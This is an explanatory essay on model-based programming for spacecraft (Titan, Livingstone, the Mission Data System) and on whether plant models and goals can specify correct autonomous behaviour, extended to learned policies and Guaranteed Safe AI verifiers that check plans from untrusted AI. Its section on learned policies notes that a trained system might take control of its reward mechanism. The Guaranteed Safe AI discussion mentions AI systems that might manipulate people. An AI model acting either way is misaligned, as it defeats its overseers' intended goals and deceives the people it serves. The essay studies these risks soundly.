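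For the modes themselves, the two tests give the same answer. Titan's estimate assigns exactly one mode to each component, so it always entails either "EngineA = Failed" or its negation. This is convenient but discards information, since Titan treats a mode with a probability of 60 per cent the same as one with 99 per cent.

Titan accepts a narrower range of "achieve" goals than the language's definition allows. A goal can join assignments only with "and", as in "EngineA = Standby and Camera = Off". A programmer can't ask for "EngineA = Firing or EngineB = Firing" and leave the choice to Titan, which is one reason to name a primary engine and a backup.

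### Hierarchical constraint automata

Before the flight, a compiler translates the RMPL program into a hierarchical constraint automaton. An automaton is a machine with a fixed set of conditions and rules for moving between them. Williams and colleagues call these conditions "locations" to distinguish them from the states of the plant. The orbit program has nine locations, which correspond to the nine lines of pseudocode.

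A location can carry a goal constraint, which the plant must start moving towards, and a maintenance constraint, which must hold for the location to stay active. Some locations contain other automata. Line 5, for example, contains lines 6 and 7, so Titan can cancel both at once when Engine A fails. Several locations can be active together, and Titan records the program's state by marking the active ones.

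The control sequencer repeats this cycle:

1. It selects the marked locations whose maintenance constraints hold in the current state estimate.
2. It joins their goal constraints with "and" to form the configuration goal.
3. Mode reconfiguration issues one command towards this goal.
4. Mode estimation returns a new state estimate.
5. The sequencer moves the marks. A mark can leave a location when the plant has achieved its goal or violated its maintenance constraint, and it follows every transition whose condition the new estimate entails.

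If no transition leads onwards, the mark disappears, as it does from line 4 once the camera is off. The program finishes when no marks remain.

A transition can have several targets, which keeps the automaton small. For "always A", a single location marks both itself and the start of A at every step, so A keeps restarting without the compiler copying it. The compiler translates "unless" using transitions that depend on the estimate *not* entailing a condition.

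The sequencer combines all the active goals into one, so goals from parallel branches must be compatible. If one branch requires the camera to be on and another requires it to be off, the combined goal is contradictory and no command can achieve it.

### What counts as a legal execution

Williams and colleagues define what it means to run such a program correctly. They treat the plant as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of a system that changes with known probabilities and whose state the controller can't see directly. Their version is a transition system like Livingstone's, with a probability for each transition, each initial state and each observation in each state, and a reward for being in each state.

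POMDP researchers usually look for the policy with the highest expected total reward, which is extremely hard to compute for large systems. Titan uses the reward only to choose among states that satisfy the current goal.

The control program is a deterministic automaton. It has an initial location, a configuration goal for each location, and a function that gives the next location from the current one and the state of the plant. (One location here corresponds to a whole set of marks in the hierarchical version.)

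An execution consists of a sequence of estimated plant states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with a program location for each. It is legal if it meets five conditions:

1. s₀ is a possible initial state of the plant.
2. Every estimate is consistent with the plant model and the observations.
3. The program starts in its initial location.
4. Every move to a new location follows the program's transition function, given the estimated state of the plant.
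5. If the plant moves from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁ by a nominal transition, then either sᵢ₊₁ is the highest-reward state that satisfies the configuration goal, or this move begins a nominal path to that state that visits no state twice.

In the orbit example, opening the first fuel valve doesn't make Engine A fire, but it begins a path that does, so it satisfies condition 5. If the valve sticks closed, that is a failure transition, and condition 5 doesn't apply to it. After the failure, the next nominal move must again lead towards the goal.

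The definition permits some poor behaviour. Condition 2 requires estimates to be consistent but doesn't require them to be likely, so an executive could satisfy it by assuming that every component has failed in a way that happens to produce normal readings. Titan avoids this by choosing the most likely of the states it tracks. Condition 5 applies to one move at a time, so read literally it would allow a machine to go back and forth between two states if each had a loop-free path to the goal through the other. Burton prevents this because the sequence it produces for a fixed goal contains no loops.

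The conditions also concern estimated states rather than true ones. If a broken accelerometer leads Titan to estimate that a firing engine has failed, switching to the backup is a legal execution. A proof that an execution is legal therefore shows only that the executive followed the program and the model. Whether the spacecraft did what the engineer wanted also depends on the accuracy of the model and on what the sensors can detect.

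### Programs with deadlines

The orbit program specifies the order of events but not their timing. Landing on Mars requires both, as Ingham shows with an entry sequence modelled on Mars Polar Lander's. The spacecraft heats its descent engine, and four and a half hours later it switches from navigating by the stars to using its inertial sensors. After another four minutes it turns to its entry orientation, and the lander separates from the stage that carried it to Mars. The sequence ends when atmospheric drag changes the spacecraft's acceleration.

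Tying the change of navigation mode to the distance from the atmosphere would be better, but the spacecraft cannot measure this distance, so operators on Earth have to calculate the delay from the trajectory and put it in the program. Ingham's version of RMPL therefore lets a control program start clocks and test them alongside the plant's state.

The plant model must also represent time. The descent engine takes 30 to 60 seconds to heat up. In an untimed model, an engine still cold after 20 seconds looks the same as one still cold after five minutes, although only the second is a sign of a fault. Ingham uses a semi-Markov model, in which the chance of leaving a mode can depend on how long the component has been in it. He represents a transition that takes time as an intermediate mode, such as "heating", with a lower and an upper time limit. He implemented the timed executive and demonstrated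 it on a representative Mars landing scenario.

### Choices and limits on risk

A control program in RMPL is deterministic, so for a given history of state estimates it always produces the same goals. Kirk, another executive from the same research group, runs programs that offer alternatives. The programmer might list two ways for a team of vehicles to reach a site, each with a minimum and maximum duration. Kirk selects a combination of activities that satisfies all the constraints and fits the schedule, and adjusts the timing during execution. According to Ingham, it works at a higher level than Titan and doesn't operate on hidden states. A later system, Drake, checks during compilation that a plan with such choices is feasible, which avoids replanning during the mission (*Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots*, 2024).

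None of these programs lets the engineer state how much risk is acceptable. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) adds such limits, known as chance constraints, for vehicles with continuous positions and speeds. A chance constraint has the form

> P(all the listed conditions hold) ≥ 1 − Δ

where Δ is the highest acceptable probability of failure. If Δ is 0.01 and the conditions keep a vehicle clear of rocks, the plan may have at most a 1 per cent chance of hitting one.

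The planner can divide this allowance among the hazards. Suppose the route passes two rocks. The chance of hitting at least one is no greater than the sum of the two separate chances, so allowing 0.5 per cent for each would stay within the allowance. If going wide around the first rock would add an hour and going wide around the second only a minute, allowing 0.9 per cent at the first and 0.1 per cent at the second gives a shorter route for the same total. The 2014 method also accounts for the motors' limits, because a vehicle already steering as hard as it can can't correct for another gust.

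The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the probabilities in the model. If the real gusts are twice as strong as the modelled ones, the true risk could be far above 1 per cent. Still, a stated limit lets the engineer trade safety against speed, which the orbit program does not allow.

Williams's group has since combined risk limits with machine learning. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's profile *Brian Williams* lists work from 2024 on risk-bounded reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and on risk-bounded help for human teams. *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (2025) continues this work with several agents that share one risk budget. The agents learn to reach goals by trial and error, with a penalty of 1 for each step. Experiments on a two-dimensional map and in four simulated indoor scenes tested whether a larger budget produces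 faster routes and whether the method still works with distant goals and more agents.

Risk is defined differently there, as 2 − 2h/r for each position, where h is the distance to the nearest obstacle and r is the distance beyond which obstacles are ignored. This measures how close an agent comes to obstacles, so limiting it does not by itself bound the probability of a collision, whereas the 2014 method does. The learned part also lacks the kind of component models that Titan needs, so an engineer couldn't inspect it in the same way.

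### State analysis and the Mission Data System

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used similar ideas in its Mission Data System (MDS), a framework for spacecraft control software. In state analysis, the design method that goes with MDS, engineers list the machine's states and how they affect each other before designing the control system. For each state, they have to answer questions such as whether a sensor measures it directly and whether estimating it requires knowledge of other states (JPL's *System Engineering*).

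In *An Ontology for State Analysis*, Wagner, Rouquette and colleagues (2012) explain that when software engineers translate systems engineers' requirements into code, the code goes wrong where the requirements leave the intended behaviour unstated. On Mars Polar Lander, for example, the restriction on the touchdown sensors never reached the software requirements. State analysis tries to close this gap by making the model itself the requirement.

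In MDS, each state has a variable that holds a timeline of its values. An estimator fills in values based on the evidence, and a controller issues commands to make the state meet the goals. JPL's *MDS Architecture* defines a goal as a constraint on the history of a state over an interval. "Keep the temperature between 10 and 20 °C for ten minutes" is a goal, while "switch on the heater" is a command. Because a goal covers an interval, the software can check throughout whether the spacecraft is meeting it.

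Barrett, Knight and colleagues (2004), in *Mission Planning and Execution Within the Mission Data System*, work through an example with a transmitter that functions only when warm. An operator asks for ten minutes of transmission, starting 6,000 seconds after a reference time. The software adds the goals that this one depends on:

1. Transmission requires a temperature of 10 to 20 °C for the whole ten minutes.
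2. Before that, the spacecraft needs between 100 and 900 seconds to reach this temperature.
3. The heater must be on during both periods.

Warming can therefore start between 5,100 and 5,900 seconds, and the software switches the heater on at 5,100, the earliest permitted time. If another goal already requires a temperature between 0 and 50 °C, the scheduler merges the two goals, since 10 to 20 °C satisfies both. If the other goal requires 0 to 5 °C, the goals conflict, and the scheduler has to look for a different arrangement.

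Burton would derive the need for the heater from a plant model. In MDS, an engineer writes the rule that transmission needs warmth and warmth needs the heater, and also writes the functions that detect when a goal has failed. Engineers must therefore do some of the anticipating that model-based programming was meant to spare them. But MDS can handle almost any kind of state, including the orientation of a rover and the files in its memory, whereas Titan's variables have short lists of possible values.

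The two systems also treat uncertainty differently. MDS stores how certain each estimate is, and an operator can set a goal for certainty, such as knowing the temperature to within a degree. Ingham regards this as a model for Titan. If the most likely state has a probability of only 60 per cent, for example, he says it might be wiser to act cautiously or gather more evidence than to carry on. His executive couldn't make a program's next step depend on that probability.

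Ingham considered the systems complementary, because Titan's mode estimation and mode reconfiguration could deduce states and commands for the whole system, which the core MDS framework couldn't do. At the time, JPL expected the Mars Science Laboratory rover, due to launch in 2009, to be the first mission to use MDS. A 2006 paper by Horvath, Ingham and colleagues, which appears in JPL's *Publications*, describes the benefits and difficulties of integrating Titan into MDS. Earlier versions of MDS reacted only once a goal had been violated. Researchers have since extended it to check repeatedly, while a plan is running, whether all the remaining goals are still achievable (*Real-Time Projection to Verify Plan Success During Execution*).

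State analysis spread slowly. Wagner and colleagues, who had been developing it for about ten years, admit that few systems engineers adopted their earlier tools because they were hard to use and took a lot of work to maintain. In response, they moved the method into SysML, a standard graphical language for describing systems that many engineers already used. They describe its application to a ground-based telescope, the European Southern Observatory's Extremely Large Telescope. The observatory was using state analysis to design the telescope's control system, which has to coordinate more than a thousand movable mirror segments.

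## What the models specify about intelligent behaviour, and what they leave out

In state analysis, the model serves as the requirement, and the title of Ingham's thesis calls timed model-based programs "executable specifications". A specification defines a correct result and leaves open how to compute it. A one-sentence specification of sorting is that the output contains the same numbers as the input, in ascending order. A programmer can prove each of the dozens of sorting algorithms correct against it. A plant model and a set of goals might similarly specify correct diagnosis and control of a machine, work that takes intelligence when people do it.

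### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises:

1. The plant model determines which histories of the machine are possible and how likely each one is.
2. The goals and costs determine which of those histories the engineer wants.
3. Together with the commands sent and the observations received, they determine which state estimates and which next commands are correct, whatever algorithm computes them.

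If the premises are true, an engineer can judge a program's reasoning against a definition. The definition makes it possible to prove that an algorithm is right in every case, or to find exactly where it goes wrong. Without it, a tester has to judge each response individually and sees only a tiny fraction of the cases.

Williams and Nayak supplied such definitions for Livingstone. They define a configuration manager as any controller that reads the sensors and sets the commands so that, at every step, either the next state satisfies the current goal or a failure has occurred. The definition doesn't mention logic, conflicts or search, so a lookup table could qualify. They also define the correct answers as sets. If Sᵢ is the set of states the machine could be in at step i, and the program sends the command μ, then:

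> Sᵢ₊₁ = all states that some transition, nominal or failure, can reach from Sᵢ under μ, and that agree with the new observations
>
> Mᵢ = all commands whose nominal transitions lead from every state in Sᵢ to a state that satisfies the goal

The first set contains the correct estimates and the second the correct commands.

The definition of a configuration manager is lenient, because any controller satisfies it if some component fails at every step. It is also too strict when no command can achieve the goal in a single step, because then no controller satisfies it. This is why Titan's definition of a legal execution allows longer paths.

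### If the model is false

One objection to the first premise is that the definition is only as accurate as the model. Unlike a sorting specification, a plant model consists of claims about the physical world, such as how valves and propellant behave. If real valves jam in the cold and the engineer has left this out, the "correct" estimates will be wrong about the actual valve, even if the program is proved to compute them faithfully.

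A less specific model can reduce this risk. If every valve has an unknown mode, the model never rules out a history merely because nobody foresaw the fault. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls this "sound overapproximation", meaning that the model covers everything that can happen and some things that can't. Her example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50, which can be accurate without being exact. But a model that allows more histories supports fewer conclusions, and one that put every component in its unknown mode would be useless, although never wrong.

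An engineer can also place less confidence in the conclusions to allow for errors in the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for this. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90 per cent over 100 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000. But ε is hard to find, because only experience with the real machine can show how often the model is wrong.

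Their more general reply is that every way of making a system safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be false, and a model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is an advantage over fault rules, whose justification usually goes unrecorded, but not a large one unless somebody acts on what the model contains. For example, the restriction on Mars Polar Lander's touchdown sensors was explicit, but the software never implemented it.

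### If the goals are wrong

The second premise is true only if the engineer has written down exactly what they want. In the orbit program, a camera that jams in the "on" position prevents both engines from firing, so the correct behaviour under the definition is to miss the planet. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this a basic problem for AI in general, because complex tasks are hard to specify without leaving a substantial gap between the specification and the intention.

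The best reply is that a person can find the gap. The flaw in the orbit program is visible in nine lines of pseudocode, and an engineer who notices it can correct the condition without changing anything else. A similar flaw would be much easier to miss in a program of several thousand lines. The definition doesn't help engineers find such flaws, because it takes the goals as given.

### If the program falls short

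The third premise is that correct answers exist, which doesn't guarantee that a program will find them. Livingstone works from a description of the possible states and applies only the rules whose conditions the description entails, so it doesn't compute the two sets above. Williams and Nayak call this method "sound but potentially incomplete", meaning that every command it accepts belongs to Mᵢ, but it may miss others that belong there.

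The valve driver shows how this happens. Suppose the program knows only that the driver is on or off, and the goal is for it to be on. The command "on" achieves this in either case. An engineer could write the relevant part of the model in two ways:

- One rule: if the driver is on or off, and it receives "on", it will be on.
- Two rules: if the driver is on and receives "on", it will be on; if the driver is off and receives "on", it will be on.

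The description entails the condition of the single rule that Williams and Nayak wrote, so the program accepts the command. If that rule is split into one for when the driver is on and one for when it is off, the description entails neither condition, so neither rule applies and the program fails to account for the command. The two versions are logically equivalent and therefore the same model under the definition, but Livingstone would behave differently with each.

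This kind of error is at least cautious. In estimation, the same shortcut adds states the machine can't be in. A command must then work from those states too, so the program rejects more good commands but accepts no bad ones. Rejecting a good command can still be dangerous if the spacecraft needs to fire an engine in the next minute. Dropping unlikely histories is riskier, because the program may lose track of the true state and accept commands that are wrong for it.

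These shortcomings show why the definition is useful, because Williams and Nayak could state exactly how Livingstone departs from it and in which direction. That would be impossible for a program whose only standard was a list of test cases.

### A tank that may be leaking

A more serious problem for the third premise is that a program can follow its definition exactly and still choose badly. Suppose a spacecraft is drawing fuel from tank A, with tank B in reserve. Mode estimation gives a 60 per cent probability that tank A is healthy and a 40 per cent probability that it is leaking. The program can keep using tank A or close it and switch to tank B. The losses are made up, with 100 meaning the loss of the mission.

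| Command | Loss if A is healthy | Loss if A is leaking | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep using tank A | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Switch to tank B | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The last column comes from the formula

> expected loss(command) = Σₛ belief(s) × loss(command, s)

Titan treats the most likely state as the true one, so it would keep using tank A, although the expected loss is four times that of switching. With these numbers, switching is better whenever the probability of a leak is above 10 per cent, but Titan would switch only above 50 per cent.

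Williams and colleagues call this approach "greedy". Burton's restriction to reversible commands doesn't help here, because the damage comes from leaving a valve open, which requires no command.

Livingstone would make the better choice because its more conservative rule covers every likely state. If the goal is for a sound tank to feed the engine, only switching to tank B is certain to achieve it. But Livingstone would also switch to tank B if a leak were very unlikely, as long as the leak was still among the states it classified as likely.

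| Decision rule | 40% chance of a leak | 1% chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the most likely state | keep A | keep A |
| Cover every likely state | switch to B | switch to B |
| Minimise expected loss | switch to B (10 against 40) | keep A (1 against 10) |

The conservative rule also fails if tank B might be faulty too, because no command then works from every possible state and the program has none to send.

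A program can also use expected loss to decide whether to gather more information. Suppose it can find out for certain whether tank A leaks by closing it for a minute and watching its pressure, at a loss of 1. The total loss is 1 if the tank is healthy, and 11 if it leaks and the program has to switch to tank B. The expected loss is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5, half that of switching at once. Titan would not run this test, because Burton only sends commands that lead towards the goal.

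The example shows that a model and goals don't determine the correct command without a decision rule, and reasonable rules can select different commands. The third premise holds once the definition includes such a rule. The usual standard for a POMDP, the highest expected total reward, defines correct behaviour clearly but is very hard to compute. A designer has to choose between a good standard that the program can only approximate and a poorer one that it can meet.

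The poorer standard is probably good enough for routine valve operations, but it isn't when one kind of mistake does ten times as much harm as the other. Comparing a few commands across the handful of states the program already tracks should also be much easier for current processors than it was for those of 2003.

### What the definition takes for granted

The definition starts from observations such as "thrust = zero", but a real sensor produces a voltage or a stream of numbers. *Satellite Control Using Rational Agent Programming* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2010) describes a separate layer of software that turns readings such as "thruster fuel pressure is 65.3" into statements such as "a thruster is broken". If this layer misinterprets a reading, the program can reason correctly from a false observation. A camera image or a spoken instruction would need far more interpretation than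 a pressure reading.

The models also leave out learning. Livingstone updates its estimate of a valve's state as evidence arrives, but not its model of how valves behave. It therefore assigns a valve that has jammed and recovered three times the same probability of jamming again as a new one. A program could reason perfectly by this definition and never get better at its job.

Livingstone and Titan also receive their goals from outside, and do not evaluate whether a goal, such as orbiting a planet, is worth pursuing. The definition therefore covers only part of what people usually mean by intelligence, namely diagnosing and reconfiguring a machine using a description and goals that people have supplied.

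### Designed behaviour and desirable behaviour

David Atkinson, who worked at JPL before joining the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, doubts that formal methods can provide much assurance about autonomous systems. In an interview with Muehlhauser, *David J. Atkinson on autonomous systems*, he says that testing and formal methods help avoid design and implementation errors. They make a machine behave "as designed" more reliably, but that behaviour may not be desirable. He adds that autonomous systems have a nearly infinite number of possible states, so these methods can't support the strong claims that engineers can make about a machine whose whole range of behaviour is known.

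Atkinson therefore studies how people come to trust a machine in operation, when the full complexity of its behaviour appears. He wants to turn the conditions for justified trust into engineering requirements. One draft requirement is that the system shall recognise when its behaviour could harm a person's interests. He admits that this raises several very hard problems. The requirement is also much harder to test than a condition such as "EngineA = Firing".

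In Muehlhauser's interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, then a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, proposes dividing the software into layers to deal with the size of the state space. Ordinary controllers and planners do the detailed work, and a small belief-desire-intention agent at the top makes the important choices. This agent explicitly stores its beliefs, its goals and the actions it has committed to, and it is the only layer an engineer verifies. Fisher hopes that its logical language could reduce a problem with 100,000 elements to 1,000 rules, or even 100. He concedes that proof methods scale poorly, so the agent has to stay small.

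Because the reasons for a choice are explicit, an engineer can check them as well as the action. In Fisher's example, a robot should reply to a request within 30 seconds at least 80 per cent of the time. A stronger property is that, with the same probability, the robot comes to believe somebody has made a request and then intends to reply. This would rule out a robot that spoke at the right moment for some other reason. At the time of the interview, Fisher's group could verify either an agent's beliefs and intentions or its probabilities, but was still working on methods for verifying both together.

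Dennis and colleagues tested this architecture on a simulated satellite in geostationary orbit. The agent diagnosed thruster faults, including burst fuel lines, chose new hardware configurations and decided when the satellite needed a new path back to its position. The satellite recovered its orbit while handling the failures. The same agent code worked for every thruster, much as Livingstone uses one component model for every valve. Dennis and colleagues remark that such a program can often also serve as a logical specification of the desired behaviour. The simulation shows that the design can work, but in 2010 they had not yet verified the agent.

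Fisher's method answers Atkinson's point about the number of states better than it answers his point about desirable behaviour. An engineer might prove that the agent always closes the valve when it believes a fuel line has burst, but that belief may be false, and closing the valve may be wrong during a critical burn. Still, the proven property is a short statement that a mission manager can read and dispute, which makes it more useful for judging desirability than a pass mark on a set of tests.

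### Learned policies and language-model agents

An engineer can also write a specification for a learned policy, but it has a weaker connection to the finished program. In reinforcement learning, a reward function takes the place of the goals and costs, and training adjusts a neural network's numerical weights so that it receives more reward. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even with the right reward, the trained system may not adopt the goal in the intended way. For example, it might learn to take control of the reward mechanism. Titan doesn't have this problem, because its program reads the goals as data in every cycle instead of acquiring them through training. Those goals can still be badly written.

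Proving properties of a neural network's weights is very difficult. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the proof but make it irrelevant to the network that runs. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that researchers can prove limits on the outputs of simpler networks, but he agreed that this is unlikely to be practical for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

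A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools and take actions. Much of its specification is in ordinary language, so a developer can ask for things that no plant model has a variable for, such as being tactful with a customer. But nobody can derive from the wording what the agent will do. Ammann makes this criticism of Constitutional AI, which trains a model on a list of written principles, because it isn't clear how the principles translate into behaviour.

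Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that should never give harmful advice to illustrate the problem. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, so a formal version would need an extremely detailed world model. A developer might instead require the chatbot never to give advice that it *believes* to be harmful. That would require a reliable way of reading beliefs from a neural network, whereas Titan and belief-desire-intention agents store beliefs as entries that an engineer can print out.

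Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that every specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as harm must be incomplete. Young also reports, from work in progress, that even simplified versions of the task of checking the meaning of a system's behaviour, when the system does the checking itself, are NP-complete. Incompleteness seems the more damaging problem, because checking the consistency of a propositional plant model is also NP-complete, and Livingstone did that well enough on a 1990s workstation.

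| System | Form of the goals | Knowledge of the world | What an engineer might prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livingstone or Titan | logical conditions | plant model | the commands follow from the model and goals |
| Belief-desire-intention agent | explicit goals and plans | explicit beliefs | the choices are right, given the beliefs |
| Learned policy | reward during training | mostly in the weights | limits on the outputs of a small network |
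| Language-model agent | training and written instructions | mostly in the weights | properties of the software that checks its actions |

Developers of learned systems therefore depend mainly on tests, which can measure how often a system fails only under assumptions about where people will use it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a car that has driven a million miles without trouble probably fails less than once in a million miles, if conditions stay the same. Even then, the estimate is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles without a failure.

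### Guaranteed safe AI

The proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is to obtain stronger assurances for advanced AI by building a formal structure around it. The structure has three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model;
- a verifier, which shows that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification relative to the model.

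The result can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more reliable with more computation.

The first two parts resemble a plant model and a set of goals. Livingstone derives its commands from the model, whereas here an untrusted, black-box AI can produce a plan by any method, and the model is used only to check the plan. Omohundro describes the checker as a gatekeeper that lets a plan through only if the AI submits a valid proof with it. Checking a proof usually takes much less computation than finding one, so the gatekeeper can be simple enough to trust.

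The proposal covers world models ranging from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, at the weak end, to causal models that human experts have fully audited and models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people, whose behaviour no model predicts well, by listing a set of possible behaviours without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier must then show that the plan is safe for every behaviour in the set. The unknown mode works in a similar way. With either approach, nobody can prove a chatbot's answer harmless if the model allows a user to do anything at all with that answer.

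Ammann suggests ways to reduce how much the model has to get right. Software can compare the model's predictions with incoming data and hand control to a simpler backup system when they diverge. The verifier might then need to show only that the backup could still recover control after the next couple of steps, not that the AI's whole plan is safe. This resembles Burton's rule of staying where it is still possible to get back, and it works only if the backup can recover control.

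Hatfield-Dodds objects that somebody would still have to show that the world model matches the world, and he would rather spend the effort on working out directly what could go wrong. He says a related idea of Omohundro and Max Tegmark's, that a DNA synthesis machine should have to prove its products safe for humans, would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that they had meant something simpler. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make any others. That is a sensible design, but it supports part of the objection, because the board has to judge harm outside the proof.

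A commenter on Andrew Dickson's critical essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* illustrates the limit with a program that controls two motors. A programmer can prove that the program will never run them in opposite directions at once. But proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in some old database server elsewhere on the internet would require a description of every system the program might affect. In the same discussion, Omohundro answers that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones so that verification is possible. This answer is convincing for the program and its motors, but less so for the old server, which somebody else designed years ago.

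Ammann accepts several of these limits. She doesn't claim that the approach solves all of AI safety, and she considers it unsuitable for chatbots. She expects it to work best in scientifically well-understood areas, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She also expects AI to make formal methods take less work, and notes that the success rate of automated provers on one benchmark rose from 26 to 63 per cent in the year before she wrote. Better provers would help the verifier, but they can't show that the world model is true.

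Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates cite narrow, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility and advanced AI when they argue for the importance of the work. He called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the paper was less than a year old and several projects were under way. But Hatfield-Dodds's complaint identifies a real gap. Ammann wants the method to contain AI systems that might manipulate people, and a third commenter asked how anyone would write a sound model of human psychology. By contrast, she is most confident about domains made up largely of machines that engineers already know how to describe component by component.

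## Writing, learning and checking the models

Engineers usually write a plant model one kind of component at a time. In MPL, Livingstone's modelling language, they define a solenoid valve once, reuse the definition for every valve of that kind, and connect the copies into larger modules, as Pecheur explains in *Verification of Intelligent Control Software*. One model, of the system that feeds propellant to the engine of the X-34 experimental space vehicle, has 535 components, 823 variables and 250 transitions, and compiles to 2,022 clauses. The Newmaap model had fewer than a sixth as many components but more than five times as many clauses, so neither the component count nor the clause count is a good measure of the modelling work.

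The engineer also chooses the values each variable can take, such as low, nominal and high, or negative, zero and positive. These choices limit what the program can infer. Suppose solar panels charge a battery while the instruments drain it. If the model records only the sign of each flow, one is positive and the other negative. Their sum could have either sign, so the program can't predict whether the battery will run down. The engineer would have to add a variable that compares the two flows, or use numbers.

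Fault probabilities are hard to estimate from data. A valve that has opened 300 times without failing could still have a failure rate of 1 per cent, because a valve with that rate would complete 300 openings without failing about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 openings without a failure. Engineers therefore often settle for a rough ranking of faults by likelihood. *Formal Verification of Diagnosability via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pecheur and Cavada, 2003) includes a valve model in which "stuck open" and "stuck closed" both have the value 3 and normal operation has 0. These values are apparently ranks of the kind that Livingstone 2 uses.

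Most measurements of effort are for a related job, turning existing software into a formal model for checking. According to Pecheur, this typically took weeks or months by hand, while the check took minutes or hours. Models for planners also needed manual work. In *A Robust Compositional Architecture for Autonomous Systems*, Brat, Denney and colleagues built one for FIDO, a JPL rover, from the interface of its control software. They hoped to generate parts of such models automatically, but expected engineers to keep adding the constraints and flight rules (restrictions on how to operate the machine).

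### What more detail buys and costs

A model can always include more physics. *Modeling Considerations for Developing Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft and Simulators* (Agia, Casadesus Vila and colleagues, 2024) compares simple and detailed models for four subsystems of a small spacecraft approaching an asteroid or a similar body.

| Subsystem | Simple model | What a detailed model adds | Main difficulty |
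|---|---|---|---|
| Power | fixed panel efficiency and battery capacity | temperature, shadows, ageing | needs data from other subsystems |
| Attitude | a rigid spacecraft | solar wings that bend and vibrate | too much computation on board |
| Navigation | simple gravity, spacecraft treated as a sphere | irregular gravity, drag, the spacecraft's real shape | the body's properties are often poorly known |
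| Communications | fixed, worst-case losses | random variation in the losses | needs statistics for the radio link |

A simple model can miss the effects of battery ageing. The spacecraft in the study has two 40 Wh batteries, and its software starts a charging cycle when the estimated charge drops to 30 per cent. If the batteries had aged and held only 60 Wh in total, but the model still assumed 80 Wh, the software would not start charging until the spacecraft had drawn 56 Wh from full batteries, which is 70 per cent of 80 Wh. The batteries would then have 4 Wh left, or about 7 per cent of their actual capacity.

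For planning, the simple formula may be more useful than Coulomb counting, even though it is less accurate, because it needs only predictions of the power generated and consumed. Coulomb counting tracks a battery's charge well by measuring the current into and out of it, but it can't predict the charge after a future manoeuvre.

Engineers can also allow for missing detail without modelling it. They typically derive attitude controllers from the equations for a rigid body, then tune them so that bending solar wings don't cause instability. In communications, they usually leave a margin of 3 decibels, which halves the planned data rate. Agia and colleagues note that this margin has no rigorous statistical justification, so it may be too large or too small.

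More detail helps diagnosis mainly by connecting subsystems. A solar panel's power depends on its angle to the sun, so the program can check the panel's voltage against the estimated attitude. If the two disagree, either one of those subsystems has a fault or the model is missing something.

The study doesn't measure how much any of this detail improves performance. Agia and colleagues simulated only the simple models, in normal conditions, and gave the software the spacecraft's true position and attitude instead of estimates. The simulated spacecraft approached its target successfully, which shows that simple models of several subsystems can work together. But the simulator used essentially the same attitude equations that the controller was designed for, so the test can't show the effect of anything those equations leave out, such as the bending of solar wings.

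### When the model is wrong or silent

Suppose the panels deliver half the power the model predicts. A panel turned 60 degrees away from the sun would cause this, because power varies with the cosine of the angle. A panel fault or a shadow from another part of the spacecraft would also cause it. The following probabilities are made up, and for simplicity they assume that each explanation fully accounts for the reading and that only one is true.

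| Explanation | Prior probability | After the reading | After the reading, if the model omits shadows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 0.1 | 0.90 | not considered |
| Panel fault | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Attitude estimate wrong by 60° | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

If the model leaves out shadows, the program diagnoses an unlikely panel fault with a probability of 91 per cent. The arithmetic is correct with or without shadows, and the program cannot detect that a possibility is missing. If it acts on the diagnosis, it may disconnect a working panel.

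The engineer could reduce such false alarms by widening the range that counts as normal, for example to anything above 40 per cent of the predicted power. The program would then ignore most shadows, but it would also miss a fault that halved a panel's output.

Leaving a fault out of the model can lead the program to the wrong component. Suppose the only panel fault in the model is a complete loss of power. Half power is inconsistent with both the working and failed modes of the panel, so the program would conclude with complete certainty that the attitude estimate is wrong. Adding an unknown mode for the panel prevents this. The program would still attribute the effect of a shadow to the panel, since a shadow isn't a fault in any component, but an operator who saw the diagnosis "unknown" would at least know that none of the described panel faults fits.

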